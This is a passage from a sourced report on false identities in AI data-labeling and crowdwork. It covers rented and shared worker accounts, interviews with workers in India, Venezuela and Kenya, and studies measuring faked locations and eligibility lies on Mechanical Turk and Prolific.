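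Workers could check their own cases if they could see their records. According to noyb's privacy complaints against Scale AI, four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and none received an answer. According to the complaints, up to 19 trackers collected data on workers, including their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of a work session, which could help a worker show that she had typed an answer and not pasted it.

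Scale AI says it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud. It said this in response to noyb, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, also a Reuters report. The statement describes the company's practice in 2026 and doesn't address the former workers' claims about 2023 and 2024.

### Records from other vendors

Most of this evidence concerns Scale AI, partly because so many of its documents leaked. A vendor that keeps its files private may have just as many false accounts. The Facebook trade also includes other vendors' accounts.

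The closest comparable leak concerns contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* summarizes a September 2026 report by 404 Media, which reviewed internal files and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of the three said people had been removed for using AI to do the work, and one of them said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Two of 404 Media's sources worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

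These removals were for using AI, not for false identities. They help interpret the Scale AI lists because much of the spam on Bulba was of the same kind. Another contractor, who has trained models for several companies, told 404 Media of choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A vendor can confirm a contractor's name, country and degree and still receive answers written by ChatGPT or worthless ratings.

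The guidelines for the OpenAI projects also cast doubt on the methods used for Bulba. They tell reviewers not to use GPTZero, a program similar in purpose to ZeroGPT, or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". Reviewers should instead judge the overall pattern, including repetitive phrasing, frequent em dashes and unusually fast work. The guidelines also tell them not to explain their suspicions to the worker, who might use the explanation to avoid detection in the future. A wrongly suspected worker therefore has little information to use in an appeal.

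According to one OpenAI document, some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. For Scale AI, the reported records include a count of removals but no matching count of workers. Neither vendor's records, as reported, include both counts for the same project, so they can't be used to compare how common cheating is at the two companies.

Arends and Cleary, writing for the investigative outlet Africa Uncensored, examined a program that lets workers at Mindrift, another labeling platform, refer people they know. An online post promised that Mindrift would treat referred applications "specially". Mindrift's normal sign-up form requires a CV and a stated level of language proficiency. The referral link opened a different form.

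Mindrift told the reporters that it assesses all applicants the same way and doesn't base its decisions on referrals. It pays the referrer only after the new worker passes its quality checks and onboarding, which gives the referrer a reason to recommend someone who can pass, but also to help them pass. The different form for referred applicants doesn't prove that they face easier checks, since Mindrift may ask for the same information later. Mindrift's records of what each group had to submit and how many passed would show whether it treated them the same.

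## Interviews with workers who share, rent or borrow accounts

A vendor's records may show that the wrong person was using an account, but they rarely show why the owner allowed it. Researchers have learned more about the reasons by interviewing workers, sometimes while watching them work at home. Julian Posada studied AI data labeling in Venezuela, and Anwar and Graham studied general freelancing in Africa. Mary Gray, Siddharth Suri and colleagues interviewed Indian workers who did many kinds of small tasks, including tagging images and judging search results. None of the arrangements these researchers describe involved rating a chatbot's answers, so what taskers told AlgorithmWatch remains more direct evidence about that work.

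### A rented account in Kerala

For *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), Gray, Suri and colleagues interviewed 118 people in person in India between September 2013 and March 2015. Of these, 62 worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 33 on UHRS, Microsoft's in-house equivalent.

One of them, Joseph, was a 22-year-old student and guitarist in Kerala. He had applied for a Mechanical Turk account in his own name but was rejected because his identity papers showed an old address and he couldn't give the site a valid new one. He bought an account from an agency, but it was soon suspended. He then found a man on Facebook who lived two hours' drive away and had an account he no longer worked on. Joseph did the tasks and gave him 20 percent of the pay.

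Joseph keeps about 20,000 rupees a month, which was then worth $330. If that is his 80 percent, the account's owner gets about 5,000 rupees, or a little over $80. In return, the owner handles the payments. Amazon mailed paper checks to its Indian workers, so he deposits them and transfers Joseph's share to him online. Other interviewees lived in towns with no bank where they could cash a check, so even a worker with an approved account might have needed someone to deposit the checks.

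As in other rentals, the two men have to trust each other, but Joseph is in the weaker position because the work history belongs to the account. On Mechanical Turk, an approval rate in the low 90s is too low for most tasks. Each task Joseph does well improves a record that he can't take with him and the owner could offer to somebody else. Still, Joseph calls the owner a "work friend", and the arrangement has lasted for years.

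The owner's 20 percent is much less than the 50 percent that went to the owner of a Canadian account, according to a Kenyan tasker quoted by AlgorithmWatch. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the shares probably differ because Joseph and the account's owner are both Indian. Joseph pays only for admission to the site and help with checks, while a Canadian account also gives access to Canadian projects and rates.

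### Families and friends

For *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, Posada interviewed 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, between February and August 2021. They labeled images for self-driving cars, classified content for moderation and checked search engine results on three platforms, which he refers to by pseudonyms. He found families sharing a single account and people with several accounts, and concludes that even the platforms may not know how many workers they have.

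María, her husband Rogelio and three of their four children took turns on two computers. The parents worked what María called full time, and the children filled in when a parent was resting, ill or cooking lunch. Posada doesn't say how many accounts they used. Only two of the four children were adults, so at least one of the workers was a minor.

Nobody in such a household needs to negotiate a percentage, since the pay goes toward shared expenses. Platform work provided most of the income in most of the households Posada studied, and the only income in many. The parents decide who works and when, and a child who does some of the labeling gets no separate pay or work record.

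Relatives also share tasks according to skill. Poonam and Sanjay, a couple whom Gray and colleagues interviewed in India, somewhat sheepishly admitted that they passed each other UHRS tasks they weren't confident about. She took the language tasks and he the visual ones. Another UHRS worker, Kali, had her sons help her sort search terms and "adult content" because they recognized more of the words. The help may well have improved the answers in both homes, but Microsoft would have credited them to the wrong person.

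Friends lend accounts too. Anwar and Graham (2020), in *Hidden transcripts of the gig economy*, interviewed 65 people in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Uganda who found work on Upwork, a large freelancing site. Upwork closed the account of Kenny, a Ghanaian graduate, because he had bid for too many jobs without winning any. He could not open another, so he and his friend Jess did data entry and wrote articles on Jess's account, sharing one desktop computer. Anwar and Graham don't report how the two divided the pay. Jess took the greater risk, since he could lose a valid account for helping someone Upwork had already removed.

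Relatives and close friends can share an account without a contract because they will see each other again. Torres-Cierpe and Tubaro's *Uninvited protagonists* (2025) distinguishes three sources of support for Venezuelan data workers: strong local ties, weak online ties, and a mixture of the two. Strangers who make paid deals depend on the weak ties, so they need some substitute for trust.

Some of Posada's interviewees used private groups for trading accounts, which charged $3 to $5 a month. Eduardo, a member, said the administrators asked for an ID, a home address, social media profiles and the phone numbers of references, and checked the ID against Venezuela's electoral register. When a member paid $100 for ten accounts and received nothing, the group used this information to find the seller. The seller had lost electricity and couldn't transfer the accounts, and the buyer got his money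 back. AlgorithmWatch's reporters bought from a stranger in an open group and had no such help.

### Managers and teams

Upwork limits how many bids each account can make a month. Isa, a Kenyan worker whom Anwar and Graham interviewed, used ten accounts, which let him make up to ten times as many bids as an honest competitor with one. Workers typically opened such extra accounts in the names of family members and friends.

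Other managers have one good account and pass the work on. Jumapili, a former teacher in a small town about 100 kilometers west of Nairobi, trained a younger man, Seghen, who had finished school but couldn't go to university. She now gives work to him and others in the town. Another Kenyan, Dabiku, passes jobs to people nearby so he can manage many contracts at once.

The manager deals with the client, receives the pay and decides what to pass on. Anwar and Graham don't report how much of it reached Seghen. He got training and paid work without first having to win a contract. That is a benefit on Upwork, because more than half of their interviewees said they had searched for between a month and a year before winning one. But the client's review goes to Jumapili's profile, so Seghen may have to start with no reviews if he stops working for her.

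A manager with ten accounts can lose one and keep working, but could lose all ten if the platform works out that one person controls them all. This may have happened to a Kenyan manager who told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

### When a platform closes the account

When the platforms in Posada's study expelled workers, those workers lost any income they had not yet received. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) reports that Appen required at least $10 for a withdrawal, and that suspended workers lost whatever was left in their accounts. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan working from Colombia, earned $6 to $8 in a bad week, so she could need two such weeks to reach the minimum.

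Appen once suspended Fuentes for "dishonest answers". It admitted that this was an administrative error, but she had to plead for months before it restored her account. As the real owner, she could write to customer service in her own name, which a tasker can't do. Joseph would have to ask the account's owner to appeal, and the owner would have to defend work he hadn't done or admit that he had rented out the account.

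Losing the account would cost Joseph $330 a month and the owner about $80. But Joseph could look for another account on Facebook, as he did after his first suspension, while the owner might never be allowed another one in his own name. That risk matters much more to an owner who still depends on the work, like Jess, than to one who has given it up. If a family shares a single account, they all lose their work when it is closed.

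Honest workers also change their behavior to avoid suspension. Akbar, a Mechanical Turk worker in Hyderabad, and his friends lived near each other but paid for separate internet connections because they feared that Amazon would suspend accounts that shared one. They couldn't find out whether this was true, because platforms keep their criteria vague to make cheating harder.

### The case for the workers

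Appen's chief technology officer told MIT Technology Review that the company adjusts its pay for each task to the minimum wage where the worker lives. Two people can therefore earn different amounts for giving the same client the same correct label. A lower cost of living only partly justifies the difference, because computers don't cost less for poorer workers. Some of the African freelancers worked from internet cafés or took out loans for second-hand laptops.

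Scale AI disputed that it paid this way. A senior executive told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that the company set pay by project, not by geography. This is hard to reconcile with Scale AI's statement elsewhere that its economists consider local rents, unless it offers different projects in different countries. It had done something similar in Venezuela. *How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, describes Remotasks Plus Venezuela, a scheme that offered Venezuelan workers training and minimum hourly wages between March 2020 and April 2021.

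The same executive said that Remotasks workers in Venezuela earned an average of a little over 90 cents an hour. In the United States, 160 data workers surveyed for the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reported a median of $15, nearly 17 times as much. The gap shows how much a Venezuelan might hope to gain from an American's account, but it doesn't measure unequal pay for equal work, because the two groups worked at different times and probably on different tasks.

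Platforms also exclude whole groups of workers, as Remotasks did when it left Kenya. Skill and patience don't always get a person in. Joseph's only known disqualification was his address. On Appen, workers had to do well on low-level tasks to reach better ones, but the low-level tasks had almost run out. MIT Technology Review reports that newcomers could get in only by buying someone else's high-level account.

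Workers have little chance of changing these rules openly. When a group of North African workers on Remotasks fought a pay cut, the company threatened to ban anyone taking part in "revolutions and protests", according to screenshots seen by MIT Technology Review. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenya's Data Labelers Association is trying to organize workers for better pay and against strict non-disclosure agreements. Until such efforts succeed, borrowing an account is one of the few things a worker can do alone. *Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) argues that the platforms are built on old inequalities between countries. On that view, a Kenyan who borrows a Canadian's name is evading a rule that was unjust from the start.

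### The case for vendors and their clients

A client that pays for the judgment of Americans has a legitimate complaint if it gets someone else's, however capable that person is. Suppose that 60 percent of Americans prefer the first of two answers but only 40 percent of Kenyans do. If Kenyans are working on 30 percent of the supposedly American accounts, the client will measure 54 percent. Hiring more raters won't help as long as the mixture stays the same. The client could correct the figure if it knew which accounts were false, or even how many, but renting or sharing an account depends on keeping that secret.

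Clients also need answers to be independent. If three raters answer a yes-or-no question separately, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, their majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. If one person gives the same answer from all three accounts, the figure is only 80 percent, and the perfect agreement makes the client overconfident. Gray and colleagues, who are sympathetic to workers helping each other, name training data for machine learning as a case where answers must be independent.

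Account sharing also threatens confidentiality, because the account owner has accepted the vendor's terms but the tasker may have agreed to nothing. If details of an unreleased model leak, the vendor will pursue the owner, who may never have seen them. A vendor also can't protect people it doesn't know about. An age limit, for example, doesn't protect a minor who does tasks on a parent's account. One of Posada's interviewees, Alcides, said members of his family hid their computers from his younger siblings while working, so that the children wouldn't see pornographic images.

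Some of these arrangements leave less work for other workers. Fuentes belonged to a group whose members sent each other links to Appen tasks, including tasks Appen had not assigned to them. This raised her income, but the tasks ran out sooner for everyone else. Appen said it had seen more workers use VPNs to appear to be in higher-wage countries, and that it looked for such accounts and closed them. Workers honestly registered in those countries may lose tasks to the VPN users.

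Vendors can also defend paying different rates in different countries. Appen says it pays above the local minimum wage, and Fuentes earned about as much from Appen as at a call center. A vendor that had to pay one rate everywhere could choose the Venezuelan rate. It might also stop hiring in countries where it no longer saved money.

Both cases are persuasive, but for different tasks. The objection to unequal pay is strong where a client only needs a correct outline around a pedestrian. When the client is paying for a particular background, a false profile still misleads them, even if the worker was treated unfairly. The unfair treatment is a reason to open more projects and pay better for them. The need to know who is bound by a confidentiality agreement applies to both kinds of task, though a vendor could meet it by registering a Kenyan worker under her own name.

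Gray and colleagues propose separating work that groups may do together from work that needs independent answers. Two of the platforms they studied already had workers collaborate. Amara put translators into small teams with a lead translator, and LeadGenius gave workers on the same task a shared chat and paid some of them to help the others. Rules like these could let Poonam and Sanjay legitimately swap tasks that don't need independent answers, but they would not have helped Joseph, who needed a platform to accept his address.

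### Judging the interviews

Interviewees who break a platform's rules have good reason to keep quiet, and a successful manager may exaggerate. Gray's team partly guarded against both by visiting people at home, watching them work and spending long periods with a core group of 40. Joseph also had nothing to sell them, unlike the account sellers whom reporters met on WhatsApp. But the story is only his side, and the account owner might tell it differently. Account owners in richer countries appear even less often in this research, because the interviewers mostly went where taskers live.

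Recruitment also affects the results. Posada found most of his interviewees through online groups, so it isn't surprising that most of them relied on such groups. Anwar and Graham asked interviewees to introduce them to others, so their sample could include several people from one circle of friends. Researchers also have to protect interviewees, who could lose income if researchers disclose what they learn. Molina, Tubaro and colleagues (2023), who draw on 57 interviews with microworkers in Spanish-speaking countries, argue that scientists treat such workers less carefully than participants they meet in person.

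None of these samples can show how common account sharing is. Gray and colleagues point out that interviews alone rarely can, and they used surveys to measure other kinds of cooperation. About 5 percent of their respondents said that when they didn't understand a task, they typically asked a friend or relative who did similar work. Most of those people may never have used another person's account.

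*How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (2021) comes closest to giving a rate of account sharing, though it combines earlier surveys of online workers and isn't about AI labeling. In those surveys, 21 percent of respondents answered yes to at least one of three questions. Two asked whether they had hired local people, or family and friends, to do online work in the past week. The third asked whether they had ever used an account that belonged to someone else or that several people shared. The 21 percent can therefore include people who only hired help and people who last used such an account years ago.

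The study then assumes that no more than two people share an account and multiplies its estimate of the number of workers by 1.21. This multiplier is right if all the respondents are account owners and each yes means one additional person. But borrowers can also answer yes to the third question. If 21 of every 100 workers share accounts in pairs, they use 10.5 accounts and the other 79 use one each. That makes 100 workers on 89.5 accounts, so the multiplier should be about 1.12.

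## Measurements of false locations on crowdwork platforms

Surveys about account sharing rely on workers to admit it. Location is easier to check because a website can look up where each visitor's internet address appears to be. Researchers have done this for thousands of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where academics have long recruited survey respondents. The most detailed figures are from 2018 and cover people who claimed to be in the United States but probably weren't.

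### From an internet address to a country

A website uses a visitor's IP address to send replies, but the address does not itself include a country. Internet providers hold blocks of addresses, and companies such as MaxMind keep databases that match each address to a provider, a country and coordinates. The country is usually right, but the coordinates are approximate. Moss and Litman report in *After the Bot Scare* that location services sometimes give dozens of addresses across a wide area the same point on the map.

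Most VPN servers are in data centers, so VPN users reach websites from IP addresses that belong to hosting companies rather than home internet providers. A detection service can list these addresses by finding out which address blocks hosting companies hold. IP Hub, a commercial service, puts non-residential addresses in one category and home addresses that someone has reported as possibly masking a user's location in a second, less certain category.

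IPVOID combines many blacklists, some of which record IP addresses linked to spam or viruses. In *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) checked the IP addresses of 576 survey respondents with both IP Hub and IPVOID. IP Hub flagged 96 people and IPVOID flagged 104, but only 67 people were flagged by both. IPVOID flagged some home IP addresses from Comcast and AT&T and did not flag some that belonged to DigitalOcean, a hosting company.

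A residential proxy gets past a list of data center addresses because its address belongs to a household in the claimed country. A list can include that address only after someone has caught it being misused, and by then the proxy service may have moved its customer to another household's address. Blocking the address also blocks the household. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) cites research showing that bots increasingly use residential proxies to defeat commercial anti-bot defenses. Researchers have responded by studying the traffic itself, and some have run their own residential proxies to see what passes through them.

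### Signals that contradict the address

A browser can report a device's time zone and language. A vendor has reason to question a Toronto account if the laptop is set to Nairobi time. But a Canadian who has just flown home from Kenya may not have reset the clock, and an immigrant may prefer menus in Swahili. Users can also change both settings, so a match is weak evidence that they are where they claim to be.

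Delay is harder to fake because signals travel through optical fiber at roughly 200,000 kilometers a second. Nairobi is about 12,000 kilometers from Toronto, so a message and its reply take at least 120 milliseconds. If a proxy in Toronto responds in 20 milliseconds but the browser behind it never responds in less than 150, the user is probably far from Toronto. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), a paper on how the choice of VPN affects internet measurements, cites one such method, CalcuLatency, which compares delays at different layers of a connection. A slow home network can produce a similar gap, so a website would need repeated measurements. Even then, it could tell that the user was far away but not which country they were in.

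Vocabulary can give a better clue to a worker's country. Moss and Litman showed workers a picture of an eggplant, which people in India usually call a brinjal. Other researchers have asked respondents to type the date, since most countries put the day before the month and Americans put the month first. These questions reveal where someone learned to write English, which may not be where they live now. They have probably also become less useful since 2018, because workers can now ask a chatbot for the American word.

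### The alarm of 2018

Many academic surveys on Mechanical Turk are open only to people in the United States. In the summer of 2018, Max Hui Bai, a psychology graduate student at the University of Minnesota, noticed that the responses to his surveys had become worse and posted about it in a Facebook group for researchers. Others soon suspected bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically.

The University of Kentucky's *MTurk research UK's Gatton College faculty making waves* recounts that three accounting researchers, Sean Dennis, Brian Goodson and Chris Pearson, had come across the problem some weeks earlier. Their respondents had given one-word answers, incoherent English and text copied from websites, and many had identical coordinates. Pearson looked up the addresses expecting providers like Verizon or AT&T, but found names such as "Joe's Data Center" and "ColoCrossing".

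These companies rent out virtual private servers. *Threats of Bots and Other Bad Actors to Data Quality* explains that such a server behaves like a separate computer but has no hardware of its own, so one data center can host an almost unlimited number of them. As with a VPN, a survey website records the location of the data center, not of the person renting the server.

*Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data* (Dennis, Goodson and Pearson, 2018) describes two independent studies in which "alarming proportions" of participants got past the usual screening in this way and gave very poor answers. The abstract does not quantify the proportions or the damage to the results. According to the University of Kentucky, removing the server-farm responses let several researchers draw more accurate conclusions from otherwise unusable data. Dennis and colleagues also warn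 that dishonest workers will probably keep finding ways around any check that relies on IP addresses, which were not designed to identify individuals.

### The share of respondents and the damage to results

Kennedy and colleagues re-examined 37 surveys, with 24,610 respondents, that three of them had run since 2013. For every survey, the researchers had requested people in the United States whose earlier work had an approval rate of at least 95 percent. In the summer and fall of 2018, about 20 percent of respondents connected through a virtual private server or from abroad. The share had already exceeded 15 percent in April 2015, three years before Bai's post.

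Some respondents had foreign IP addresses and did not hide their location, perhaps because they forgot to. About 18 percent of them were in Venezuela and 12 percent in India. The group also blamed Venezuela in an article for a general audience, *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018). But the respondents who hid their location may have come from other countries, and the companies that rent out the servers don't reveal who their customers are.

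The group then ran two new surveys to test whether people with suspicious IP addresses gave worse answers. The first, in August 2018, paid 75 cents, and 576 people completed it. IP Hub identified 71 of them as using a virtual private server, and another 25 had unmasked foreign addresses, together 16.7 percent of the sample. Respondents had to give their age twice in different forms, name their city twice and say what the survey was about. At least one of these checks was failed by 2.8 percent of people with ordinary American addresses, 23.9 percent of server users and 32 percent of those with unmasked foreign addresses.

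Other answers also suggested that the flagged respondents weren't American. The correlation between calling oneself a conservative and being a Republican was 0.86 among people with ordinary addresses but 0.45 among server users. Server users also took 135 seconds to answer four questions about American politics, while the others took 30. They got fewer right, even though they had probably been looking up the answers.

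The survey also contained an experiment, which the group used to measure the harm to a typical study. Flagged respondents reacted to differences between the treatments only 0.284 times as strongly as the rest. If a share *s* of a sample reacts *k* times as strongly as everyone else, the measured effect is (1 − *s*) + *sk* times what it would be without them, which is 0.88 for *s* = 0.167 and *k* = 0.284. Kennedy and colleagues measured 0.87 when they compared the full sample with the unflagged one. Flagged respondents therefore reduced the measured effects by about 13 percent, which was not enough to change the study's conclusions.

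In September 2018 they paid 1,440 people $2 each and found that a higher share, 26.3 percent, had masked or foreign addresses. About 17 percent of those who passed two ordinary attention checks, which ask the respondent to select a particular answer, still had suspicious addresses.

In *The micro-task market for lemons*, Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021) surveyed 2,000 people in August 2018 and reached a total similar to Kennedy and colleagues' by a different method. They counted foreign IP addresses (6 percent), addresses that appeared more than once (5.3 percent) and addresses on IPVOID's blacklists (16.1 percent). After they allowed for overlaps and a few missing addresses, 20.3 percent of the sample was suspicious. The agreement between the two studies is weaker than it looks, because IPVOID and IP Hub had flagged many different people when both checked the same sample.

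Ahler and colleagues are often cited for finding a larger effect on results. In June 2020 they told about 1,500 respondents that unemployment had fallen slightly, and credited either President Obama or the Republicans in Congress. Respondents they had no reason to doubt rated the change 12.5 points more favorably when their own party got the credit, compared with 5.3 points for suspicious respondents. Across this question and a similar one about inflation, including the suspicious respondents reduced the measured effect by 28 percent.

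The 28 percent reduction overstates the harm done by false locations. Only 12.1 percent of the June sample had suspicious addresses, while about 30 percent had given implausible combinations of answers, such as claiming both to have an artificial limb and to belong to a gang. Joking or careless Americans could account for much of the reduction. It was 10.1 percent in an experiment within the 2018 survey, when far fewer people gave such answers.

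### Software or people

Moss and Litman tested the bot theory directly. They work for CloudResearch, which sells researchers tools for recruiting and screening Mechanical Turk workers, and their article promotes the company's tools for blocking suspicious locations. CloudResearch later recalled that, before the test, its team had suspected people rather than bots, partly because anyone skilled enough to write a bot probably had better things to do than cheat academics.

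Moss and Litman used company records to identify 560 workers who had submitted more than 80 percent of their tasks through known server farms. They offered these workers $2 for a 20-minute study, and more than 140 took part. For comparison, they recruited 100 other workers, using the company's tools to block suspicious locations.

Everyone in both groups passed a captcha, a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for software. The researchers also laid over one question a second form that a program would fill in but a person could not see, and nobody filled it in. Most of the server-farm group failed a simple English test that 96 percent of the comparison group passed. In the server-farm group, 89 percent called the eggplant a brinjal, while 95 percent of the comparison group called it an eggplant.

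Kennedy and colleagues, citing an undated report by TurkPrime (later renamed CloudResearch), put the share who said "brinjal" at a little over half. The two figures may come from different samples. Either would suggest that many of these workers were in India, but not necessarily everyone who used a server to hide their location. Moss and Litman had invited the heaviest users, and someone running an unattended bot might not have responded.

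Researchers with no commercial interest also found that respondents were people rather than bots, with a few possible exceptions. Every respondent whom Ahler and colleagues asked to pass a captcha did so. In Kennedy and colleagues' first survey, six respondents stopped at the captcha, five of whom were using virtual private servers, so a few bots may have been present. In their second survey, no respondents stopped at the captcha.

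Response times support the same conclusion. Moss and Litman's server-farm group took almost twice as long as the others, and Ahler and colleagues' suspicious respondents were slower too. This fits people who are struggling with English or doing several tasks at once better than a program or someone who clicks at random. It also conflicts with Ryan's (2020) summary of the research in *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, which said that most of these respondents were foreigners who clicked through surveys as fast as possible.

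### Measurements since 2018

Amazon responded in 2019 by requiring official identification from American workers, shutting down sites that traded accounts, and monitoring workers' networks and devices. When Ahler and colleagues ran a comparable survey in July 2020, suspicious addresses had fallen by half, to 9.8 percent, and foreign ones to 0.7 percent.

But about 17 percent of respondents in that survey wrote the date with the day first. Some may have been immigrants, and others may have been abroad and using addresses that no blacklist contained. A fall in suspicious addresses can therefore mean either that fewer people are hiding their location or that people are hiding it better.

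Recent figures from Prolific, which also supplies raters to AI companies, are much lower. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used IP Hub, the same service as Kennedy and colleagues, to check 1,800 Prolific respondents in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. It found one VPN user in the American sample and three in the British one. Eight of the American respondents and 55 of the British respondents appeared to be in other countries, and 54 of those 55 appeared to be in the United States.

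| Survey | Platform | Respondents | Share with a suspicious address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues, August 2018 | Mechanical Turk | 576 | 16.7% |
| Kennedy and colleagues, September 2018 | Mechanical Turk | 1,440 | 26.3% |
| Ahler and colleagues, August 2018 | Mechanical Turk | 2,000 | 20.3% |
| Ahler and colleagues, July 2020 | Mechanical Turk | 409 | 9.8% |
| *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, United States | Prolific | 1,800 | at most 0.5% |
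| *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Britain | Prolific | 1,800 | at most 3.2% |

The platforms already differed in 2019 and 2020. Ahler and colleagues also examined four surveys from those years on Lucid, a commercial source of survey respondents, and found suspicious addresses for only 0.6 to 2.2 percent of respondents. Companies that manage a standing panel can drop people who cheat repeatedly, while a researcher who uses Mechanical Turk twice a year has little reason to investigate anyone. Low figures on a managed platform don't show how many people use residential proxies, because IP Hub would usually classify those proxies as ordinary households.

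In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin paid people in the United States to complete a five-minute survey for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). On Mechanical Turk, 40.8 percent of the 49 participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none of the 50 on Prolific, though with so small a sample the true share on Prolific could be as high as about 6 percent. Closely related addresses can indicate one team, one person with several accounts, or strangers using the same service, but they don't show which country anyone was in.

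A worker with a real American address may still answer carelessly. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave workers 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". For more than 96 percent of the pairs, people on Mechanical Turk who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Kay recruited in the United States in 2024 but did not check where respondents were, so the study does not measure how many lied about their location.

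Medical researchers who recruit online have also encountered people with false locations. *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* reports 431 fraudulent sign-ups to a study between 4 July and 2 August 2024, including 73 in one day. The warning signs included invalid Australian phone numbers and IP address locations. *Lessons Learned Identifying and Controlling Fraudulent Participation in Online Randomized Trials* describes what appeared to be an organized group from Nigeria joining a study of people with HIV in the United States. The researchers enrolled ten of the group's members and assigned four of them to a treatment group before noticing.

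### From surveys to AI labeling

AI labeling gives people more reason to fake a location than surveys do, because it pays more. Ahler and colleagues paid 60 cents for a survey of about ten minutes in 2018, or $3.60 an hour, while a British contractor at Outlier started at $15 an hour. Ahler and colleagues warn that unusually high pay attracts foreign workers to surveys meant for Americans. Kennedy and colleagues found more suspicious addresses in a survey that paid $2 than in one that paid 75 cents, but they had also stopped requiring workers to have completed 100 tasks for the $2 survey, so the higher pay may not be the reason.

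Vendors now check more than a survey researcher does, but in 2018 Mechanical Turk already required people who signed up from the United States to provide American bank and tax details. Kennedy and colleagues point out that a foreign worker could get around this by having a relative or acquaintance register, signing up while visiting the country, or buying an American's account. Some of their suspicious respondents may therefore have been using borrowed or purchased accounts like those people now trade for AI labeling.

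A labeling platform also has many more chances to notice a mistake than a single survey does. If a worker forgets to turn on a VPN in one session out of 50, a single survey has a 2 percent chance of recording the real IP address. A platform that records 100 sessions has an 87 percent chance of catching at least one lapse, if the lapses are independent. Repeated checks help less against a worker whose proxy is always on, or relatives who share an account in the same house and have no location to hide.

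The findings about quality are the least applicable to AI labeling. Someone with poor English who answers a 75-cent survey loses almost nothing by guessing, since researchers often approve all the answers at once. A worker on a rented labeling account has to satisfy reviewers and so has more reason to answer carefully. Careful answers from the wrong country can still distort a measure of national opinion, but the reductions of 10 to 28 percent found in political experiments cannot be used to predict by how much.

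### Missed evaders and flagged travelers

Researchers often treat the share of workers they catch using false locations as a minimum, because they can't count those who hide successfully. *Upon Repeated Reflection*, a study of a reasoning test, shows how easily workers can avoid being counted. In August 2018, the study's survey software blocked many attempts from Venezuela, but some of the same worker accounts then got in with American IP addresses. A researcher who checked only the final addresses would have missed them.

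But some of the people caught may be honest, such as Americans who use a VPN for privacy or take a survey while on vacation abroad. Kennedy and colleagues argue that server users gave answers about as bad as those from people with unmasked foreign addresses, which would be unlikely if many were ordinary Americans. In their first survey, however, 23.9 percent of server users failed the checks, compared with 32 percent of the openly foreign group. If honest users failed at the normal rate of 2.8 percent and dishonest ones at 32 percent, about 28 percent of the server users would have been honest. The samples are too small for this estimate to be reliable, and in the second survey server users did worse than the openly foreign group, which suggests that few were honest Americans.

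The same group also tried blocking people at the start of a survey. It first told respondents to turn off any VPN, then turned away 85 of 406. None used the appeal process, and only one complained, saying he or she was an American abroad. This suggests that the block excluded few honest people, but an honest traveler might not bother to dispute the loss of a small payment. A worker who loses an AI labeling account has much more reason to appeal.

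The British respondents on Prolific suggest more clearly that a foreign IP address can belong to an eligible participant. Those who answered from American IP addresses mentioned British issues. If all 54 of these people really were eligible, a strict rule against foreign addresses would have wrongly excluded 3 percent of the sample. Some signs of fraud are even less specific. *Flagged for Fraud* lists "yellow flags", such as a Gmail address or a camera left off, that are nearly universal among impostors but also common among genuine participants.

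The share of people a check flags depends on both how many evaders it misses and how many honest people it wrongly flags. If *s* is the true share of evaders, *d* the share of them the check detects, and *q* the share of honest people it wrongly flags, then the flagged share is *f* = *sd* + (1 − *s*)*q*, so *s* = (*f* − *q*)/(*d* − *q*). Ahler and colleagues found a flagged share of 9.8 percent in July 2020. If their method caught half the evaders and flagged no honest people, the true share was 19.6 percent. If it caught 95 percent of evaders and wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest people, the true share was 7.4 percent. The flagged share is lower than the true share only when the evaders the check misses outnumber the honest people it wrongly flags.

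A vendor could estimate *d* and *q* by having people in known places log in, some through proxies, and recording whom its system flags. Without such a test, a vendor that blocks 5 percent of its accounts for false locations doesn't know whether the true share is higher or lower.

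## Studies of false claims about language, skill and eligibility, and of the tests meant to catch them

A worker can live in the right country and use their own account but still have invented the profession that got them a task. An IP address can't verify such a claim, so a vendor has to believe the worker, test them or ask for proof. Most experiments on false claims like these come from paid academic surveys, which also recruit particular kinds of people. Researchers can compare what people claim when the claim earns them money with what they say when it doesn't.

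### Lying to qualify

Lynch (2019), in *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility*, describes an experiment she and her colleagues ran to test whether payment makes people lie about their eligibility, and whether larger payments make more of them lie. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* gives the figures for the experiment, which asked about flu vaccination. In the control group, 52.2 percent reported a recent flu shot. In groups told that only vaccinated people were eligible, the figures were 63.1 percent for those offered $5, 62.8 percent for $10 and 62.1 percent for $20. When the researchers wanted unvaccinated people instead, the figures fell to 46.5, 41.8 and 46.7 percent.

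The groups differed only in the eligibility rule and the payment, so the researchers could measure deception by comparing the groups' answers, without identifying individual liars. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* describes an earlier study that used the same logic with virtual dice. The rolls workers reported differed from what chance would produce, even though little money depended on them.

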